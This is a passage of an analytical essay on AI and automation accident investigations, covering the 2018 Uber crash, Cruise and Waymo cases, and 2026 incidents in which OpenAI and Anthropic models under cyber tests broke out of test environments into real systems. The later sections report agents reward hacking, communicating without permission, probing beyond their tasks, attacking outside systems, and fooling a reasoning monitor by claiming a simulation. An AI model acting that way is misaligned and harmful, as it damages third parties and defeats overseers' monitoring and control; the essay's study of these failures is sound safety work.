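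These results weaken the claim that better management can achieve little until science explains trained models. Once people can measure a failure, they can often reduce it by trial and error, as steamboat owners did with boiler explosions. But success depends heavily on the tests. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't generalize. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping for a luckier score. They acknowledge that agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark. The company whose detector missed the man in the dark coat may have had no benchmark for people like him before the crash.

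Even a good benchmark can mislead, because language models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, as Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made their larger models more likely to recognise tests.

### From the laboratory to the road

An experiment can establish that a model fails under certain conditions, but several other things have to happen before anyone is hurt. The risk per trip from one kind of failure is roughly

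P(conditions occur) × P(model fails in those conditions) × P(failure causes harm).

Laboratory experiments mostly measure how often a model fails under a given condition, which is only one factor in the risk of an accident. Suppose a car's detector misses 80% of people when its camera sends badly pixelated pictures. If the camera develops that fault while a person is in the car's path on one trip in a million, and a radar or an attentive driver prevents nine out of ten collisions, the risk is 0.000001 × 0.8 × 0.1, or one collision in 12.5 million trips. If the company removes the radar and nobody is watching the road, the risk rises tenfold, although the detector hasn't changed.

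Researchers look for failures and publish the striking ones, so the number of papers about a failure is a poor guide to how many accidents it causes. Emergent misalignment, for example, would cause an accident only if someone fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and then gave it work in which bad answers matter. An investigator of such an accident would want to know who chose the examples and why nobody tested the model on other subjects.

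Published research changes what an accident investigator can reasonably expect of a company. Before 2025, a company that fine-tuned a model on flawed code had little reason to check how the model answered medical questions. A company that does the same now has a specific warning and a fairly inexpensive test to run. The model's behaviour is still just as hard to explain, but if the company skips the test and somebody is hurt, the accident will look much more like an organizational failure.

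## The investigation of the 2018 Uber crash

At 9:58 on the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Twenty months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report shows how the software classified Herzberg and predicted her path during the last six seconds before the crash, and describes what the person supervising the car was doing.

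### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. It had eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The system had been in control for 19 minutes, on a test route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The car was going about 44 miles an hour (71 kilometres an hour), just under the limit, on a dry road with street lights.

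The software classified every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, where there was no crossing.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
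|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later classes) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
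| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. No sensor or computer had reported a fault.

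Each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's previous positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg, who was walking across the road, as a new object that appeared to be standing still. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from the speed of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

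The software predicted her path wrongly even when it had some of her tracking history. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not change her classification, so it had up to a second of her movements to work with. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, apparently because bicycles usually do.

Uber had also written rules for emergencies, defined as situations that required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden increase in braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, the software braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the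 impact.

According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same NTSB investigation, Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. That fear was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though investigators did not link those collisions to false alarms.

### The operator's attention

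Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console about 15 minutes before setting off, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators record unusual events, but the tablet's data contradicted her account.

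The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and investigators calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. They seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, which is cautious because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. At 19.7 metres a second, with the deceleration of 9 metres per second squared that police measured on that road, the car needed *v*²/2*a*, or about 21 metres, to stop, so a driver could have started braking fully as late as 1.1 seconds before impact and still avoided the crash.

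It is less certain whether a driver would have seen Herzberg. She was wearing a dark coat and appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at night found it much brighter than the recording suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar clothes from 194 metres away, but he was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew someone was there.

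Automation complacency is people's tendency to pay too little attention to an automated system because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB had already found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make its human supervisor less reliable. Uber's cars would therefore need supervision most urgently when their operators had become used to not having to intervene.

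The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But she set up the phone before the trip began, and the NTSB also described her longest look down, which lasted 26.5 seconds, as deliberate. A single case can't show how much of her behaviour came from the automation and how much from a choice she might have made in any dull job. Either way, Uber had reason to expect such distraction, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

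### Uber's choices

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, saying that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person could have noticed Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

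Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the system's design limit for handling pedestrians. A British research centre then tested a standard XC90 at a speed within that limit, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly, which is better evidence than the simulation.

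Uber supervised its operators poorly. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of Vasquez. She had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Using a phone at the wheel was grounds for dismissal, but Uber gave nine of the 18 operators it caught extra training instead.

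NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the self-driving group had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations did a safety manager's job without experience in it. Uber knew that people cross roads away from crossings, and it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them. However, its software did not include crossing away from a crossing among the goals it could assign to pedestrians.

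### The state and the street

Arizona placed very few requirements on companies testing self-driving cars. The governor's 2015 order required only that a person, inside the car or elsewhere, direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued two weeks before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars always had an operator inside, so the company submitted nothing and no official reviewed its plans. Federal guidance invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments, but the federal road safety agency did not evaluate the ones it received.

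Better rules might not have stopped this test. After the crash, Pennsylvania published guidance that a company testing above 25 miles an hour needs either a second person in the front of the car or one operator with extra training. Uber could have met that condition by giving Vasquez extra training and still sent her out alone.

Herzberg had taken methamphetamine, which can severely affect perception and judgement. Signs on the central strip told people not to cross there, but the strip also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

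### Probable cause and punishment

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and to monitor the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed these three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Dobbe's later chapter therefore describes the finding correctly, unlike his earlier paper with Raji.

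The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which adds that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). KTNV reported that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. By then Uber had left the self-driving business. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

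### Removing one factor at a time

The counterfactual test described earlier is a way to find which realistic decision would have prevented an accident. It helps to first take each factor in turn and ask whether the car would still have hit Herzberg if only that factor had been absent.

The NTSB does not identify which parts of the software Uber had trained, so the labels "probably trained" and "hand-written" in the table are inferences. The first is based on how engineers usually build software that recognises objects. The second means that investigators describe an explicit rule, such as a threshold or a fixed delay.

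| Factor | Kind | If this factor alone had been absent |
|---|---|---|
| The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian | Technical, probably trained | Probably no crash, if the correct class had stayed constant |
| It discarded her earlier positions whenever her class changed | Technical, hand-written | Uncertain |
| It gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crossing | Technical, hand-written | Same crash, because it did not classify her as a pedestrian |
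| It held back the brakes for one second | Technical, hand-written | Same crash, with an earlier alarm |
| It did not brake hard merely to soften a collision | Technical, hand-written | Same crash, at nearly the same speed |
| Vasquez was looking down | Human | Probably no crash |
| Herzberg crossed away from a crossing, probably impaired | Human | No crash with her |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Organizational | Probably no crash, or a much slower one |
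| Uber used one operator instead of two | Organizational | Possibly no crash |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings | Organizational | Possibly no crash |
| Uber had no safety plan or safety manager | Organizational | Uncertain, since a plan works only by changing other choices |
| Arizona did not review test plans | Organizational | Uncertain |

Removing the one-second delay would have changed little, although it looks like the worst of Uber's rules. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 metres a second. It could not stop in that distance within Uber's braking limits, so without the delay the software would have sounded the alarm a second earlier and then slowed the car gradually.

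If Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften a collision, the car would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber let the deceleration rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach their full 7 metres per second squared. With full braking from the start, the car would have hit her at about 18 miles an hour, because a car that starts at speed *v* and brakes at a constant *a* over a distance *d* arrives at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*ad*). After the crash Uber made the limit on how fast deceleration could rise four times as high and dropped the other two rules. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

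The remedy suggested for the imaginary detector, a rule to stop for any solid object, would have helped less than one might expect. Radar detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, but she did not enter the car's lane until about 1.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 28 metres from her and needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit, even if the brakes responded without delay. To stop comfortably, the software had to predict that she would keep walking. It might have been able to do this from her past positions alone, without classifying her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or something else.

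### How each age can claim the case

An engineer of the technical age can point out that the software never correctly identified Herzberg, although the sensors had detected her for 5.6 seconds. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the technical findings as "a cascade of poor design decisions". The technology was certainly immature, but probably only one of the five technical factors lay in a trained component, so the crash only weakly supports the argument from missing specifications. The other four were rules that a colleague could have read and questioned before the crash, for instance by asking what happens when an object's class changes. The crash was also not an epistemic accident in Downer's sense, because Uber expected its software to make mistakes and had put a person in the car for that reason.

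The official probable cause and the criminal conviction both fit the human-factors age, since they focus on the operator. But blaming only Vasquez's carelessness leaves out what researchers already knew about monitoring. A human-factors specialist would probably object to the job itself, which required one person to stay ready for rare emergencies without being alerted when the software detected one.

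The organizational claim is stronger. Uber could have kept the second operator, reviewed its recordings or made Volvo's braking work alongside its own system, all without a better theory of perception. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had two people in each car, a camera that raised an alarm when the driver looked away, and Volvo's braking switched on. Radar interference had been a real obstacle to using Volvo's braking, but Uber removed it by changing a frequency. Under the counterfactual test, the crash was mainly organizational, because Uber had specific reasons to take these precautions beforehand and could afford them.

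The finding about safety culture goes further than the evidence. Investigators documented missing plans and neglected supervision, but they did not compare Uber with a similar company that had avoided a fatal crash. They also can't show that a better culture would have led Uber to reconnect the Volvo system, which it had switched off for technical reasons.

The table can't be used to divide responsibility into percentages either. Removing any one of several factors would probably have prevented the crash, so an advocate of any of the three ages can truthfully say that their factor was necessary. Some factors would have been easier to remove in advance than others. Uber could have put a second person in the car within a day, but it could not simply decide to have a classifier that recognised everyone.

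### What the investigation could not reveal about perception

The NTSB worked from data that Uber supplied, including a playback of the sensor recordings. The group that examined the automation had three members, one each from the NTSB, Uber and Volvo. The group's timeline lists changes in classification but not how confident the software was in each one, or how close it came to choosing "pedestrian". Neither the timeline nor the final report describes the training data, so readers can't tell how many examples it included of people pushing bicycles at night.

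It is also unclear why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB report says it was because she was crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, which IEEE Spectrum took to mean that the software could recognise pedestrians only near crossings. Elsewhere, the report says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crossings but did not expect them to cross there. If a hand-written rule prevented the correct classification, the one factor that was probably trained would count as hand-written instead, and the crash would not support the argument from missing specifications at all.

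Experiments could have settled this. Engineers could have run the original software again on the recorded data, then changed one thing at a time by removing the bicycle, adding a crossing to the map or moving Herzberg to another part of the road. They could also have tested the software on many other people pushing bicycles, to find out whether it regularly failed to recognise them or Herzberg was a rare exception. The investigation reports only a simulation by Uber with a newer version of the software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. Uber had changed the path prediction and the emergency rules, among other things, so we can't tell from the result which change made the difference.

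The NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of a driving system's perception would be hard to develop. Its six recommendations dealt with safety assessments, applications for testing permits and safety management. It did not recommend investigating why the software had failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle.

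## Investigations of AI accidents from 2023 to 2026

The Uber crash had technical, human and organizational causes, but it was a single accident in an early test programme. Four later cases can show whether this combination of causes is common: a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, and two sets of break-ins by AI models during security tests.

The effects of a company's changes after an accident are also evidence about the cause. If accidents stop after the company changes how people supervise its model but not the model itself, the organizational explanation becomes more likely. If they continue until the company retrains the model, the technical explanation becomes more likely. Uber changed its software, staffing and emergency braking together, so its later record can't show which change mattered.

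### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Fortune (2024), the taxi's software had labelled the impact as a side collision, so the taxi began to pull over. Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find out why. Carrier Management (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the taxi that had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's position. Because of these errors, the taxi kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

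Pulling over after a minor collision makes sense because it clears the lane. Cruise could instead have made its taxis stay still after any collision until a person had checked the cameras. That would have blocked traffic after some trivial bumps, but it wouldn't have required better perception. It would have relied on that person, though, and Cruise's internal investigation could not establish what its remote staff had seen that evening.

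The better-known findings concern what Cruise told regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one reason was the department's belief that the company had not mentioned the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. Another Fortune (2024) article quotes the firm's criticism of "poor leadership" and an "'us versus them' mentality with regulators". The firm also found that Cruise initially thought it had shown regulators the relevant parts of the video. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the firm found no deliberate deceit.

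These findings describe what Cruise's managers did after the woman was hurt, so they don't establish that this was an organizational accident. According to the engineer Dan Luu's notes on the review, the lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and their mandate excluded the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes. They therefore didn't ask whether better management would have prevented the dragging.

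Cruise stopped all its driving, even in cars with a person at the wheel. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. Cruise also changed the software that controlled how its cars responded after a collision, in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, so nobody found out whether new managers could have run the old software safely.

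### Waymo and the school buses

In every American state, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. Although this rule is clear, driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta in the autumn of 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October after media reports of a case in Atlanta.

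Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car might stop for a school bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

The old feature had caused no such problem before, and the new prediction method may well have been better in general. The problem came from combining them, much as Perrow's theory would suggest. Waymo doesn't say whether the prediction method was a trained component, though such methods usually are. Either way, engineers could have tested each new release against the law on school buses. The recall report doesn't describe the tests they ran before this release.

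Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The violations continued. Austin's school district counted 20 by 1 December and 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) and an earlier CBS News report. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the update. The update may still have reduced violations, since the first known one came only eight weeks before the update was complete, the period since then was much longer, and NHTSA gives no rate per encounter with a bus. But because violations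 continued after the update, Waymo's stated cause can hardly have been the only one.

The NTSB, which had investigated the Uber crash, described a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

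That case fits the human-factors age better than Waymo's original explanation suggested. The software had stopped the car and requested help, and a person gave the wrong answer. A human-factors specialist would want to know what the worker could see, how many cars she was helping and how long she had to reply, but the preliminary report doesn't include these details. A technical explanation is also possible, because better perception software might not have needed help.

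On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district says Waymo refused. Waymo answered that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That total is hard to compare with Waymo's without knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

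Waymo did restrict its service over a different problem in 2026. Its software could drive cars into standing water on faster roads, and according to NHTSA's recall letter, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent remedy. It could have limited service around schools in a similar way, so under the counterfactual test, the school-bus violations after 20 November look largely organizational. Waymo had a specific reason to stop at certain hours, and the main cost would have been lost fares. The overall benefit to children is less certain, because some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, and they also pass school buses illegally.

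Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026 and credits better vehicle behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools were closed for part of that time, and Waymo doesn't say whether it also changed how its remote workers operate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were working as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step. They got out of the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

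OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames both the models and the company. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding answers elsewhere. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. The agents also communicated when they were supposed to work separately, adopted one another's goals, and rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

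OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and the training reinforced this. Unauthorised communication also increased, and OpenAI believes it began as an unintended generalization from exercises in which agents were supposed to cooperate. No programmer wrote a rule telling the agents to do these things, so this case supports the technical-age argument much better than the Uber crash does.

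But OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it hadn't used them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the communication or grasp its importance, and the tests resumed. This is close to what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy.

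OpenAI had checked the test environment beforehand, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. If the break-in had happened in May, it might therefore have been an epistemic accident. But by July, people in the company had already seen agents reach the internet. OpenAI could have switched on its existing monitors or kept the tests stopped until it understood what those people had seen. Either step would have been a much smaller burden than Hugging Face's loss and OpenAI's later delays, so the break-in counts as organizational under the counterfactual test.

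OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT customers, and found that a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that a company can make a model much safer without retraining it. But a large reduction may not be enough when many copies are running. If the share of agents that attacked the infrastructure fell from one in ten to one in a thousand, a test with 1,200 agents would still produce about one attack on average.

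METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, also investigated. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says METR spent six days at OpenAI without payment. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. It concluded that they were trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI adds that many agents already had the answer and kept going because they misunderstood the scoring.

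METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's request, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the days from 14 July until OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July. So outsiders could check what the models did, but most of the evidence about OpenAI's managers comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strictly, requiring monitoring for its most capable models and training models to stop when a task is broken. It also set clearer rules about who can halt a run. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Because OpenAI changed the model's environment, its training and the company's procedures together, it will be hard to attribute the company's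 later safety record to any one of these changes.

### Anthropic's tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

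Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. The earlier judgement had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their situation, usually that they were in a simulation. For the later assessment, researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence the models were given. The NTSB did not report a similar experiment on Uber's original software.

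Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems. When researchers made it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. In July Anthropic had been somewhat reassured by a third, more advanced model that stopped on its own. When researchers reran the scenario, that model usually continued, so the original outcome was probably luck.

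Anthropic now describes two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness, in addition to the open internet connection. It found no single root cause in the models' training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, had suggested that training tasks that reward cheating played a part. To test the general idea, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model then attacked systems more severely than Anthropic's released models did.

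By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. If the flawed tasks did contribute to the incidents, then production pressure, an organizational factor, helped cause behaviour that looks purely technical. Better checking would probably have reduced that behaviour, even though nobody could have predicted exactly what the model would do.

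The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. In a later simulation, where the task's only solution lay outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The dangerous conditions may have been rare, but the model was likely to fail when they occurred. Anthropic could have removed the conditions by checking the internet connection. The company didn't know how likely the failure was because its tests before release never included such a task.

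Anthropic was also slow to notice the break-ins. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar noted in a letter that the earliest of the three had gone undetected for about three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious.

Anthropic paused its tests, introduced a monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen, and asked outside testers to confirm before each test that internet access is off. It believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in the simulation, so the company can't yet rely on training alone. One of its new monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim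 that the environment was simulated.

### What the remedies can prove

| Case | Stated cause | Main remedies | What followed | Author of the main report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Software misjudged the collision; managers dealt badly with regulators | All driving stopped, new managers, new software | The robotaxi business closed | Firms hired by Cruise |
| Waymo | A new prediction method conflicted with an older feature | New software | More violations; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo | Waymo, with separate NHTSA and NTSB inquiries still open |
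| OpenAI | Misaligned models, missing safeguards, missed warnings | Isolation, monitoring, retraining, new rules for stopping work | Some work resumed under new controls; the largest training run was still on hold in late August | OpenAI, with a limited outside review |
| Anthropic | Internet left on, biased reasoning, recklessness | Isolation, monitoring, rules for testers, better training tasks | Newer models misbehave less often in simulations | Anthropic, with an outside review agreed |

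None of the companies changed only its organization and then ran the same model under the same conditions for long enough to see whether the accident recurred. Waymo came closest to changing only the technology. The remedy in its recall report was new software, and the violations continued. This slightly favours the organizational explanation, but the later violations may have had technical causes that the update didn't address.

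Successful containment wouldn't show what caused the accidents either. The Therac-20's software was faulty even though circuits contained the faults. If Anthropic's models cause no more break-ins because testers now switch off the internet, we'll know that managers could have prevented the earlier ones. But the models' behaviour could still be the reason that a small mistake with an internet connection led to an attack on strangers.

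The two cases from 2026 therefore weaken the premise that better management can't prevent such accidents, but give some support to the premise that trained models behave in ways nobody predicted. Nobody could have read the habits of OpenAI's agents in advance, as they could most of Uber's faulty rules. However, people at OpenAI saw some of those habits weeks before the break-in.

Companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations. A misconfigured connection is easier to repair than a reckless model, and blaming departed managers may be easier than admitting that a product is unsafe. Anthropic's first explanation was the more comfortable one for the company, which deserves credit for withdrawing it. Anthropic has since given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate and let it interview employees and read records from outside the dates of the incidents. The limits OpenAI set for METR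 and Redwood had excluded the weeks when its staff first saw the warning signs.

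## Counts of causes across many accidents

Counting causes across many accidents might show which causes are typical, which a single investigation can't do. It could also test the idea that technologies pass through the three ages as they mature. If they do, technical causes should account for a large share of accidents when a technology is new and a smaller share later. Counts for aviation go back to the 1920s, and several groups of researchers have recently made similar counts for AI.

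### The 80/20 claim

People in aviation safety often say that machines caused about 80% of early accidents and people 20%, and that the proportions have since reversed. *Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA)* (Escobar, 2001), a trade magazine article, makes this claim but gives no source, dates or data. The textbook *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis* describes the same "ironic reversal" more cautiously, saying only that most early accidents could reasonably be blamed on the aircraft and that human error now plays at least some part in 70% to 80% of accidents. The origin of the early 80% figure is obscure, and counts from the 1920s contradict it.

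In 1928 the US government's National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) designed a standard form for classifying the causes of accidents. According to Holloway and Johnson's *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*, the army, the navy and the Department of Commerce applied it to 1,432 military and 1,400 civil accidents from before 1929 and attributed slightly less than half to pilot error. A 1930 newspaper article, *Growing Safer*, attributed about 20% of American accidents to structural and engine failures and 50% or more to human failure. The claim that the machine caused 80% of accidents could still be true of aviation's first two decades, but by the late 1920s its share was probably far below that.

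NACA's example shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of cause. An imaginary pilot, John Doe, is flying a seaplane at 200 feet when the engine stops because a gear tooth has cracked. He starts to land on the open sea, changes his mind, turns towards a bay, stalls and crashes. The form let analysts divide an accident by percentages, and the committee assigned 75% to Doe, who had missed two chances to land safely, and 25% to the engine. It traced the cracked tooth to faulty manufacturing and admitted that its division was "more or less arbitrary", since somebody's mistake lies behind every defect. It counted only the people operating the aircraft as human causes.

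Critics objected that the percentages would vary from one analyst to the next. The committee replied that its members had each scored the same six accidents separately and had differed very little. But they had designed the form together, so they may have agreed more than outsiders would.

### Fewer machine failures or more human ones

The human share can grow without anyone making more mistakes. In this invented example, people cause exactly as many accidents per flight as before:

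| Accidents per ten million flights | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by machines | 160 | 10 |
| Caused by people | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 50 |
| Human share | 20% | 80% |

The human share would also be 80% if accidents caused by people had halved to 20 and those caused by machines had fallen to 5. The pilot James Albright points out in *Accident Rates* that the actual trend was similar: pilots caused a growing share of accidents but a falling number of them, even though there were many more flights.

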